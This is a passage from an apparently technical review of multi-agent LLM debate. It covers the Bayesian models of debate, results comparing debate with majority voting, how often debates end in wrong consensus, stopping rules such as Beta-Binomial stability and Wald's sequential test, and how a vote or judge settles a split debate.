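Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their agents grade other models' work, for example by choosing the better of two responses, and they debate the grade among themselves. In the mathematical model, each question has a true concept, $\theta^*$, meaning the right way to understand it, and one or more false concepts, $\theta'$. An agent starts with some belief in each concept and updates by Bayes' rule when it reads the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

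$$\frac{P(\theta^* \mid x, z)}{P(\theta' \mid x, z)} = \frac{P(\theta^*)}{P(\theta')} \times \frac{P(x \mid \theta^*)}{P(x \mid \theta')} \times \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P(z_j \mid \theta^*)}{P(z_j \mid \theta')}.$$

The last factor contains one ratio for each response. A response that fits the true concept much better than the false one has a high ratio and moves the agent strongly towards the truth.

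The proof rests on several assumptions:

- An agent that holds the true concept is more likely to answer correctly than one that holds a false concept.
- The question itself is more probable under the true concept.
- No agent rules any concept out in advance.
- Given the concept, the responses are independent of one another.
- At least one opening response fits the true concept better than any false one.

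Hu and colleagues conclude that a debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the opening answers.

The main difference from the urn is that responses can carry different weights. Suppose an agent starts out undecided between the true concept and one false concept, and reads three responses. One contains a sound derivation that is ten times as probable under the true concept as under the false one. The other two contain mistakes, each twice as probable under the false concept. The odds in favor of the true concept become $10 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 2.5$, so belief in it rises from 50% to 71%. In the urn, the same three responses would add one correct ball and two wrong ones, and belief in the right answer would fall.

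But a correct start doesn't guarantee this. If the sound derivation is only twice as probable under the true concept, the odds become $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and belief in the truth drops to 33%. Good reasoning has to be convincing enough to outweigh all the bad reasoning around it, and Hu and colleagues' assumptions don't ensure that. Their proof in effect compares a set of responses with the same set minus the good one, so it shows that adding a good response to an otherwise unchanged set helps, but not that one good response outweighs six bad ones.

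The proof has a second gap. It relies on debate making the average agent more accurate, and on the vote on the opening answers being only marginally more accurate than the average agent. But a vote can be much more accurate than that. In Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test, a single agent scored 81.4% and a vote among five scored 99%, so debate would have to raise individual accuracy by nearly 18 points to match the vote. Even if each round made every agent more accurate, it wouldn't follow that debate beats voting.

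Both models also treat every new response as independent evidence, even though from the second round on the agents have read one another's responses. If two agents copy a mistake from a third, a reader in either model counts the three responses as three independent pieces of evidence for the wrong answer.

### Debate against voting in Hu and colleagues' own results

Hu and colleagues compared a vote among seven agents with a debate among seven agents that ran for up to ten rounds. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with positive numbers where debate did better. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images, so the researchers used the vision version of Qwen for those two benchmarks. They give no Llama results for either one.

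| Model | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA | MLLM-Judge | JudgeAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Debate won 15 of the 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one. Most of the standard errors are between 2 and 4 points, so many of the differences could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for Gemini's six wins out of six. These wins fit the idea that debate needs agents that can recognise a good argument. GPT-4's flat results in Choi and colleagues' tests don't fit it so well, although the tasks were different.

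Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to easy tasks, where most agents agree from the start and debate adds little. This could explain a tie, but not Llama's loss on BIG-Bench, where the agents judged whether statements about sports were plausible. The vote there was right 81.8% of the time and the debate 74.0%, so the agents must have abandoned many correct majority answers during debate.

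They also counted how many of the seven agents were right after each round. On JudgeBench, that number varied widely across debates at first, but two exchanges later most debates had either seven correct agents or none. We would expect this pattern from convergence whether or not it favours the right answer, so a unanimous final round may be weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

### How many disputes end in a shared mistake?

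In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted how often debaters agreed on a wrong answer, as part of a study on when a system should pass a question to a person. They used three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, and ten-option multiple-choice questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge. Each debate had an opening round and three exchanges. Each agent gave a probability for every option, then in the next round read a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities.

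The agents disagreed in the opening round on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the last round, they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these 1,963 questions (23.9%). The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of a majority vote, in per cent.

| Subject | Disputed questions | Ended in wrong consensus | Vote on opening answers | Vote after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
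| Mathematics | 256 | 31 (12.1%) | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Physics | 313 | 50 (16.0%) | 84.0 | 89.9 |
| Chemistry | 288 | 55 (19.1%) | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| Engineering | 312 | 75 (24.0%) | 67.6 | 80.0 |
| Economics | 135 | 35 (25.9%) | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Health | 145 | 46 (31.7%) | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Psychology | 126 | 42 (33.3%) | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Law | 388 | 135 (34.8%) | 60.8 | 66.7 |

Most of the wrong agreements formed quickly. There were 278 after one exchange, 414 after two and 469 after the last.

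Wang and colleagues don't report how many disputes ended in the correct answer, but their totals give a minimum. Across all 4,158 questions, 3,434 debates ended in unanimous correct answers, 586 in wrong consensus and 138 without unanimity. The agents had agreed from the start on 2,195 questions. Disputes accounted for 469 of the 586 wrong agreements, so the other 117 came from questions without an initial dispute. That leaves at most 2,078 of those questions that could have ended correctly, so at least $3{,}434 - 2{,}078 = 1{,}356$ of the unanimous correct answers must have come from disputes. This is 69% of the disputes, or nearly three correct endings for every wrong one. The same calculation gives at least 56% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and at least 61% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rates of wrong consensus there were 35.1% and 28.9%, respectively.

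Debate doesn't necessarily cause a correct ending, because two of the three agents may have been right from the start. The vote columns are a better measure of its benefit. Debate improved on the opening vote in all eight subjects, by 12.4 points in engineering and 0.8 in psychology. The subjects where disputes most often ended in error are mostly those where debate helped least, although law is an exception, with a gain of nearly six points.

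These results are much more favorable to debate than Choi and colleagues'. The choice of agents probably explains part of the difference. Choi and colleagues mostly used identical copies of one model, which can learn little from one another. Here, Qwen-3 32B alone scored only 50.5% on engineering, compared with 70.1% for Claude Haiku, so it could improve a lot by reading the other agents' answers, and each improvement made the vote more accurate.

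Extra reasoning may explain even more of the improvement. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its own answers alone for three rounds, its accuracy on engineering rose from 58.4% to 78.3%, close to the debate's 80.0%. The debate never led self-review by more than 2.5 points in any of the eight subjects, and in chemistry self-review was ahead by 0.1 points. The comparison with the opening vote also gives the debate an advantage, because the debate used twelve responses per question and the vote used only three.

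### Persuaded or outnumbered?

Wang and colleagues attribute wrong consensus to social reinforcement, but their counts don't distinguish this from persuasion by argument. An agent that switches has seen the others' reasoning, how confident they are and how many of them agree, and any of these could have caused the switch. Some of the 469 wrong agreements may also have started with three different wrong answers, in which case no agent gave up a correct one.

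Choi and colleagues came closer to a test by adding conformity on purpose. In a version they call MAD-Follower, each agent has a 30% chance in every round of simply taking over the previous round's majority answer. In another, MAD-Conformist, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it and ignores everything the others write. With Qwen and five rounds of debate, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was as follows:

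| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8% |
| MAD-Conformist | 75.2% |
| MAD-Follower | 75.8% |
| Vote on the opening answers, no debate | 76.9% |

Making agents copy the majority gave better results than the ordinary debate, which suggests that the agents weren't good at weighing arguments. Nearly all of the gain came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where the majority was usually right at the start and the ordinary debate led agents away from it. On most of the other benchmarks, the versions differed by about a point or less. Copying the majority still did worse than a vote taken before the debate began.

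A further version, MAD-oracle, uses the answer key. As soon as an agent gives the correct answer, the program locks it in for the rest of the debate. This raised the average to 82.9%, six points above the opening vote. Agents evidently reach right answers in these debates and then abandon them. But the figure somewhat overstates their ability, because an agent that keeps changing its answer at random will eventually land on the right option and have it locked in.

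*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens before and after agents read each other's arguments. Its system, DREAM, uses two copies of Llama 3.3 70B to decide whether a passage of text supports an answer to a search query. One copy starts from the stance that the passage is relevant and the other from the stance that it isn't, but either can change its stance. In the first round, each agent sees the other's stance but not the reasons for it. In the second, each reads the other's reasoning, and people decide if the agents still disagree.

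DREAM's two agents, which start on opposite sides, labeled 116,622 passages. They agreed on 104,438 after the first round and another 8,126 after the second, leaving 4,056 (3.5%) for people. More than nine in ten agreements came before either agent had read the other's arguments, and with only two agents there was no majority to conform to. Those first-round agreements were not the result of persuasion. They mostly mean that the model gives the same label whichever side it starts from, which is a useful check on its consistency.

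Agreement between debaters who start from opposite stances is an effective check on an answer. Ban and colleagues had experts label 700 passages as relevant or irrelevant. A single Llama agent correctly labelled 97.5% of the relevant passages but only 50.2% of the irrelevant ones. When two debaters agreed within two rounds, they were right on 98.4% of the relevant passages and 91.9% of the irrelevant ones. Their remaining errors still leaned towards "relevant", as the single agent's had. Both debaters were copies of one model and shared its bias, which the opposite starting stances only partly corrected.

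To measure the effect of further rounds, the researchers had another copy of the model settle the remaining disagreements and averaged the accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages:

| Maximum rounds | Irrelevant passages | Relevant passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 93.2% |

The second round, the first in which the agents could respond to each other's reasons, clearly improved the labels. The third slightly improved the labels on irrelevant passages and worsened those on relevant ones by about as much. In a separate check, Ban and colleagues found that more rounds did not consistently reduce the share of false agreements. Higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, lowered label quality and led to longer explanations that drifted towards "irrelevant".

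The gain in the second round suggests that the arguments helped, but the agents also had a chance to reconsider their answers, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it reviewed its own work. Showing the agents each other's labels without the reasons would help separate these effects.

Better evidence that the arguments are useful comes from the crowd workers who labelled the cases the two agents couldn't settle. Groups of three workers, deciding by majority, averaged 87.3% without the debate record and 92.0% with it. They also agreed with one another more often when they had the record. A debate can therefore produce arguments that help people judge a case even when those arguments don't bring the agents to agreement.

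## How can a system tell that more rounds will not help?

In an adaptive break, the judge ends the debate after deciding that someone has found the answer. Other stopping rules instead look for signs that the debate has stopped progressing. The simplest sign is unanimity. In the debates that Wang and colleagues used to count wrong consensus, stopping at the first unanimous answer took an average of 1.4 to 1.8 rounds, depending on the subject. But the accuracy of those answers ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%, and this rule cannot end a debate that stays split.

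Ideally, a designer would know whether another round is more likely to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. No one can observe this during the debate, so every stopping rule measures a proxy.

### Stability across a batch of questions

Hu and colleagues have seven agents grade other models' work, and they end the debate when the agents' accuracy stops changing. After each round, their program counts how many of the seven agents gave the correct verdict on each question.

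The program then fits a curve to the list. If every agent had a 60% chance of being right on every question, more than half the questions would have four or five correct agents, and only about 3% would have none or all seven. Real debates look very different, with most of the counts at 0 and 7 after a few exchanges. A Beta-Binomial distribution can describe this, because it lets the agents' chance of being right, $\psi$, vary from one question to the next. The variation follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Hu and colleagues mix two of these distributions:

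$$S_t \sim w_t\,\mathrm{BB}(7, \alpha_1^t, \beta_1^t) + (1 - w_t)\,\mathrm{BB}(7, \alpha_2^t, \beta_2^t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of correct agents in round $t$. One component might describe the questions that the agents handle well, and the other the questions they handle badly. The weight $w_t$ is the first component's share of the questions. The program finds the five parameters by alternating between estimating how likely each question is to belong to each component and refitting the components using those estimates.

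Finally, the program compares the new curve with the one from the round before. Let $F^t(\psi)$ be the share of questions, according to the fitted model, on which the agents' chance of being right is at most $\psi$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the widest gap between two such curves:

$$D_t = \max_\psi \left| F^t(\psi) - F^{t-1}(\psi) \right|.$$

Suppose the model gives 40% of questions a chance of one half or less in one round, and 43% in the next. If that gap of 0.03 is the widest at any point, $D_t = 0.03$. The debates stop once $D_t$ has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. One round isn't enough, because $D_t$ can rise again. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the image benchmark JudgeAnything, it fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and didn't settle until round 6.

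The rule needs labelled answers, because the program has to count correct verdicts. It stops a whole batch of debates at once, since five parameters can't be fitted to the one number a single debate would provide. The paper therefore gives one stopping round for each model and benchmark. On new questions, a designer could at most run the rule on a labelled sample and use the result as a fixed round limit. Counting the agents who hold the most popular answer would remove the need for labels, but it wouldn't distinguish seven agents who are all wrong from seven who are all right.

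Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule stopped after 2 to 8 of the 10 available rounds, with an average of 5.1. Accuracy was 0.34 percentage points lower on average than with all ten rounds, and at most 1.03 points lower. These differences are well within the error margins, but stopping early was less accurate in 18 combinations, equally accurate in four and more accurate in none, so the later rounds probably still helped a little.

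The stability rule probably saves less computation than the round counts suggest. In Hu and colleagues' procedure, debate on a question already ends when all seven agents agree, so the rule can save computation only on questions where they still disagree.

A much simpler rule, stopping every debate after three rounds, did nearly as well. With Gemini, it scored between 0.03 and 0.61 points lower than the stability rule, which ran debates for four to eight rounds. The stability rule used more rounds on all six benchmarks, although Hu and colleagues describe it as using fewer in this comparison.

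### Stability in a single debate

It is possible to check for stability one question at a time and without an answer key. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, ran debates between eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, each of which read two randomly chosen others per round. One stopping rule ended the debate when the majority answer had stayed the same from one round to the next twice in a row. A stricter version also required a low value of

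$$U_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{H_t}{\log n} + c_t\right).$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are and is zero when all agents agree. The term $c_t$ is the share of the $n$ agents that just changed their answer. $U_t$ had to be below 1/3.

Some debates meet this threshold even though the agents are far from agreement. If eight agents split four against four and nobody changes position, $c_t$ is zero and $U_t$ is $\log 2 / (2 \log 8) = 1/6$. The rule treats this debate as settled, provided that the system breaks the tie the same way each time.

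The table gives average results on five benchmarks. The cost is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 14 rounds) | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Majority unchanged twice | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| Majority unchanged twice, low $U_t$ | 77.2% | 18,600 |
| Always stop after round 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |

Both stability rules need two unchanged steps, so neither can stop before round 3, and the fixed limit was bound to use the least compute. More importantly, the additional rounds didn't improve accuracy. The accuracy differences are small, and the experiment gives no reason to think eleven more rounds justified using more than four times the compute.

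A fixed round limit can raise accuracy with one model and lower it with another, and the round count alone doesn't show a designer which will happen. With GPT-4.1, stopping the debates after round 3 lowered accuracy on school maths from 96.0% to 91.3%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, the same limit gave higher accuracy than running all 14 rounds on all three benchmarks tested, for example 58.7% compared with 54.7% on GPQA.

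### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which is used to monitor clinical trials and factory output. The test decides between two hypotheses, here that the debate has converged and that it hasn't, using as few observations as possible.

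After each round $r$, a judge model reads the agents' latest positions and scores how closely they agree, from 0 to 1. The judge supplies only this measurement, $s_r$, and a formula decides whether to stop. The formula needs two curves: $f_1$, which describes the scores to expect if the debate has converged, and $f_0$, which describes the scores to expect if it hasn't. It adds up the evidence over $R$ rounds:

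$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log \frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable chance of declaring convergence when there is none, and $\beta$, the acceptable chance of missing convergence when it has happened. These error rates are not the Beta parameters above. The debate ends in "consensus" if $\Lambda_R \geq \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and in "no consensus" if $\Lambda_R \leq \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Otherwise it continues, up to a cap of eight rounds. With both error rates at 0.05, the thresholds are $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ and $-2.94$, so the debate stops when the scores are at least 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

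In Morandi's worked example, $f_1$ is a Beta(6, 3) curve with a mean of 0.67, and $f_0$ is a Beta(3.5, 6) curve with a mean of 0.37. The evidence from one score $s$ is then

$$\log \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} = 2.5 \log s - 3 \log(1 - s) - 0.577.$$

| Score | Evidence | If this is the first score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +4.71 | Stop: consensus |
| 0.70 | +2.14 | Continue |
| 0.65 | +1.50 | Continue |
| 0.50 | −0.23 | Continue |
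| 0.20 | −3.93 | Stop: no consensus |

A debate that scores 0.65 in round 1 and 0.70 in round 2 has a total of $1.50 + 2.14 = 3.64$. This is above the threshold of 2.94, so the debate ends after two rounds. Together, the two scores are about 38 times as probable in a converged debate as in an unconverged one. A debate that scores 0.50 in every round has a total of only −1.84 after eight rounds, and it ends there because it has reached the round cap.

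Wald's error guarantees assume that each score is independent of the previous one once we know whether the debate has converged. Scores in a real debate are correlated because the agents tend to repeat themselves. In Morandi's simulations, the two error rates rose from under 2% with independent scores to about 7% with a correlation of 0.6, above the 5% target.

### Results with real models

Morandi then tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. He fitted the curves on 40 other questions from each benchmark, separating the debates that ended with the right answer from those that ended with a wrong one. As a result, the test now shows whether the scores look like those of debates that end correctly, which is more useful to know than whether the agents agree. The designer needs an answer key, but only for the calibration questions.

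The table compares the test with a vote on the opening answers and with a five-round debate. A call is one request to a model.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
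| | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K, the test ended 98% of debates after one round and used about a quarter as many calls as the five-round debate. The two-point loss in accuracy is probably chance, since the error margin is about 4.4 points and nearly all of these debates stopped at the opening answers, which the vote also used. The vote needed even fewer calls. Debate didn't improve accuracy on either benchmark for models this strong, so it would have been best to skip it.

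On MMLU, the test failed, and 99.5% of debates ran to the maximum number of rounds. The judge's average score was 0.95 in the calibration debates that ended wrongly and 0.93 in those that ended correctly. Because the two score distributions were almost the same, each new score added almost nothing to $\Lambda_R$, and the total almost never reached a threshold.

Morandi considers the ability to detect this failure the method's main benefit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the curves, $D(f_1 \| f_0)$, is the average evidence that one round provides if the debate has converged. Dividing the threshold by this divergence roughly predicts the number of rounds needed. The divergence was 9.80 on GSM8K and about zero on MMLU, so the designer could have known from the 40 calibration questions that the test wouldn't work on MMLU. A cap rate near 100% is another sign of this failure.

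However, the calibration uses very little data. If the debaters were as accurate on calibration questions as on test questions, we would expect fewer than one wrong debate among the 40 from GSM8K, and two or three among the 40 from MMLU. The $f_0$ curves must therefore come from a handful of debates at most.

In one of Morandi's examples, a park has 6 girls and twice as many boys, and the debaters are asked how many children there are. All three correctly answered 18, and the judge gave a score of 1.00. $\Lambda_1$ was 266.7, against a threshold of 2.94. Forty questions can't justify that much certainty. The number comes from extending the fitted $f_0$ curve to scores where it had little or no data. If the three debaters had agreed on a wrong answer, the judge would probably have given the same score, and the debate would have ended just as quickly.

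### Deadlocks and swaps

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, look for patterns in the answers themselves. Two agents built on different models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, first answer alone. If they agree, the system returns their answer. If they disagree, they debate for up to three exchanges while the program watches for two patterns:

- Deadlock (AB, AB, AB): both agents keep their own answers twice in a row.
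- Oscillation (AB, BA, AB): each agent adopts the other's previous answer twice in a row.

Either pattern ends the debate and sends the question to five new agents, as does reaching the limit. Two of the new agents solve the problem from scratch, and three read a summary of the last exchange. They then vote, and the two independent agents each get an extra third of a vote if they agree with each other. (This bonus rarely matters. It changes the result only if two of the reviewers back a second answer and the third reviewer backs yet another one, which would otherwise be a tie.)

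In one deadlock, the debaters had to work out how many hours a week Mike spends writing if he sends two five-page letters to each of three pen pals and takes six minutes per page. The correct answer is 3 hours. One debater said 6, the other said 3, and neither changed its answer. Four of the five new agents voted for 3.

In one oscillation, Brandon's phone is four times as old as Ben's, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Suzy's is one year old. One debater said that Brandon's phone is 12 years old and the other said 8. Each then announced that it agreed with the other, which left them as divided as before. The vote went four to one for 8, the official answer, although 12 is also defensible if "two times older" means three times as old. (The printed trace shows the same two answers again after the second exchange. Under the paper's own formulas that isn't a second swap, so either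 the trace contains a mistake or the program works slightly differently.)

On 1,474 questions from MMLU, the stages performed as follows:

| How the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debaters agreed at the start | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| The debaters agreed during the debate | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| The new agents voted | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |
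| All questions | 100% | 86.3% | 1,977 |

Agreement at the start was a good sign that the answer was correct, but agreement reached through debate was wrong more than a third of the time. A system therefore shouldn't treat the two kinds of agreement alike, though the difference doesn't show that debate did harm, because only the harder questions were debated. Questions that went to a vote were almost as likely to end with a correct answer as those on which the debaters came to agree.

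Averaged over six benchmarks, HCP-MAD scored 82.5% with 2,137 tokens per question. An ordinary debate among copies of Qwen scored 79.0% with 6,111 tokens, and self-consistency with three samples from Qwen scored 78.1% with 1,376. Much of the gain seems to come from combining two different models. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two models with copies of one, accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, about the same as self-consistency with Qwen (82.6%).

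The pattern rules probably contribute much less. They can't end a debate before the second exchange, and the limit ends it after the third, so they save one exchange at most. Liu and colleagues report that switching off "adaptive stopping" increased token use on MMLU from 1,977 to 2,753 per question. To account for that increase alone, the pattern rules would have to save about 14,000 tokens on every question that reached the vote, which is far too much for one exchange. The paper also counts stopping when the debaters agree as adaptive stopping, and that probably accounts for most of the difference.

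There is still some reason to end these debates early. Raising the limit from four rounds to six, counting the opening answers, left accuracy on MMLU unchanged and lowered it on GPQA from 54.0% to 50.0%. The drop on GPQA is only eight of 198 questions.

The prompt also contributes to deadlocks in this system. It instructs debaters to change their answer only if they find a specific error in their own reasoning. Once a debater has kept its answer for two rounds, the prompt adds that this consistency suggests high confidence and that the debater should be especially cautious about changing. With these instructions, two debaters may keep disagreeing even when one has a better argument.

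### Whether to start a debate at all

Since many debates can't improve on the first answer, a system can save the most computation by skipping them. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) trained a small neural network to decide whether to hold a debate. A single model first answers the question, then must argue for an alternative and state its confidence in each. The program extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as length, readability, counts of nouns and verbs, and words that express hesitation. The network uses these features and the stated confidence to calculate a score between 0 and 1, and the system starts a debate if the score is below 0.7.

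The idea is that debate can fix the errors that come with hesitation. A high score should mean that the answer is either right, or wrong in such a fluent and coherent way that debate wouldn't help. But the network was trained only on whether the first answer was correct, not on whether a debate would have corrected it.

Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others, three of which involve images. The table gives accuracy, with tokens per question in brackets, for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

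| Benchmark | Single answer | Always debate | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6% (653) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3% (1,945) | 89.8% (7,803) | 90.3% (2,601) |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% (2,245) | 81.0% (8,796) | 81.3% (3,489) |
| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0% (1,720) | 89.4% (6,777) | 90.8% (2,893) |

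iMAD can beat constant debate because debate also spoils correct answers. On GSM8K, debating every question would have corrected 19.1% of the answers and spoiled 14.0%. iMAD debated only about 22% of the questions, and in doing so it kept most of the corrections (16.2%) and avoided most of the damage (2.7%).

The GSM8K result needs some caution, however, because some of the errors that debate "corrected" may have been answers cut off by the token limit. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues allowed 2,048 and measured the same model at 95.6% without any debate, 24 points above Fan and colleagues' figure. On MMLU, where the two papers' figures for a single answer agree, iMAD was slightly less accurate than constant debate but used less than a third of the tokens. It missed about as many correctable errors there (3.5% of questions) as it fixed (3.4%).

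Skipping a debate also doesn't mean that the answer is right. On MedQA, iMAD skipped the debate on 86.5% of the questions, and about 18% of those answers were wrong. A debate would have corrected roughly a third of these errors. iMAD is designed to skip the debate when it would not correct the error, as with the rest, and it returns these wrong answers in the same way as its correct ones.

### What the rules measure

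| Rule | What it measures | Where it needs known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-Binomial stability | How much the pattern of accuracy over a batch has changed since the last round | In every round |
| Unchanged majority | Whether the leading answer has stopped changing | Only to choose thresholds |
| Sequential test | Whether agreement scores resemble those of earlier debates that ended correctly | In calibration |
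| Deadlock and oscillation | Whether two debaters keep or swap their answers | Nowhere |
| iMAD | Whether a first answer resembles earlier answers that were wrong | In training |

Under these rules, a debate can look settled while the agents are still divided or wrong. A four-to-four split can pass the unchanged-majority test, and so can eight agents who share a mistake. Even the Beta-Binomial rule, which uses the answer key in every round, compares only the change in accuracy, so a batch that stays at 30% correct meets its condition as easily as one that stays at 90%.

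The sequential test comes closest to measuring whether the answer is right, but on MMLU the agreement score did not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system that measures this more directly. After each round, the system finds earlier debates in a similar state and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how reliable the current answer is. It stops only if that bound is high enough, and it passes the question to a person if the rounds run out first. Conformal stopping also bases the decision to answer on reliability rather than stability. It ends a debate when calibration on known answers leaves only one plausible option.

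## If the agents still disagree, should a vote or a judge decide?

A stopping rule can end a stalled debate, but the system still has to return an answer. Suppose three agents debate a question for three rounds and then state how confident they are, from 0 to 1:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | A | A | 0.4 |
| Agent 2 | B | B | A | 0.4 |
| Agent 3 | C | B | B | 0.9 |

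The result depends on the decision rule:

- A majority vote on the last round gives A, by two votes to one.
- A vote weighted by confidence gives B, by 0.9 to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.
- A count of the answers in all three rounds gives a tie, with four for A, four for B and one for C.
- A rule that requires unanimity gives no answer.

The last-round vote assumes that all three agents are equally reliable. The weighted vote works only if more confident agents are right more often. The count over all rounds gives agent 2's abandoned answer, B, more weight than its final answer, because agent 2 held B for longer.

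None of these rules uses the arguments. If agent 2 switched to A because it found a mistake in its case for B, A is probably right. If it merely deferred to agent 1, its vote adds very little evidence for A. A judge who reads the debate might be able to tell which happened.

### Seven rules on six datasets

Kaesberg and colleagues kept the agents, prompts and questions the same and changed only the decision protocol, although the consensus debates ended about two rounds sooner than the voting debates. They tested three consensus thresholds and four kinds of voting. In simple voting, each agent has one vote. In ranked voting, it ranks all the answers. In cumulative voting, it divides up to 25 points among them, and in approval voting, it can support several.

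With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus across three reasoning datasets, while consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher across three knowledge datasets. The appendix repeats the comparison with the larger Llama 3 70B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for SQuAD 2.0, where the score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The voting averages exclude approval voting.

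| Dataset | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

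Voting's lead over consensus on reasoning comes from SQuAD and MuSR, since the gap on StrategyQA is only 0.2 points. The 26.4-point gap on MuSR disappears with the larger model. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this gap to the small model's failure to follow the prompt in the consensus debates, so it is probably weak evidence about which rule chooses better answers.

The SQuAD gap remains with the larger model. With the small model, though, consensus did better on questions the passage doesn't answer, where the agents should say so, and voting did better on the rest. We would expect this if consensus debates simply ended in "unknown" more often.

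Consensus also has a smaller lead over voting on knowledge tasks with the larger 70B model, 0.7 points instead of 2.8, and voting is ahead on MMLU. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge, but with the 70B model the support for this advice comes mainly from one reading test and MMLU-Pro.

Approval voting often reached the limit of five rounds without a decision. The software is then supposed to fall back on the first agent's answer, which should keep accuracy close to that of a single agent. But with the 70B model, approval voting scored 50.2% on MMLU, compared with 72.7% for a single agent, so the fallback may not have worked as described.

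Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of discussion rounds before a simple vote on StrategyQA, from one to ten. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, apart from an unexplained jump at round ten.

Changing what the agents read before voting affected accuracy more than switching between voting and consensus, which changed it by 0.2 points on StrategyQA. In the default set-up, one agent proposes an answer and the others mostly polish it. Making every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy on the same dataset by 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which the agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous round and otherwise didn't communicate, raised it by 7.4 points.

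### Weighting votes by confidence

In ReConcile, a 2023 system from Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal, each agent gives an answer and a confidence estimate. According to Tillmann, the researchers compared a plain majority vote, a vote weighted by stated confidence, and a vote weighted by confidence calibrated to correct for the models' general overconfidence. The calibrated vote did slightly better than the other two.

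Calibration can reverse a result. Suppose that on earlier questions the agents in the opening example were right 60% of the time when they stated a confidence of 0.9, and 35% of the time when they stated 0.4. B's weight then falls to 0.60 and A's to 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, so A wins.

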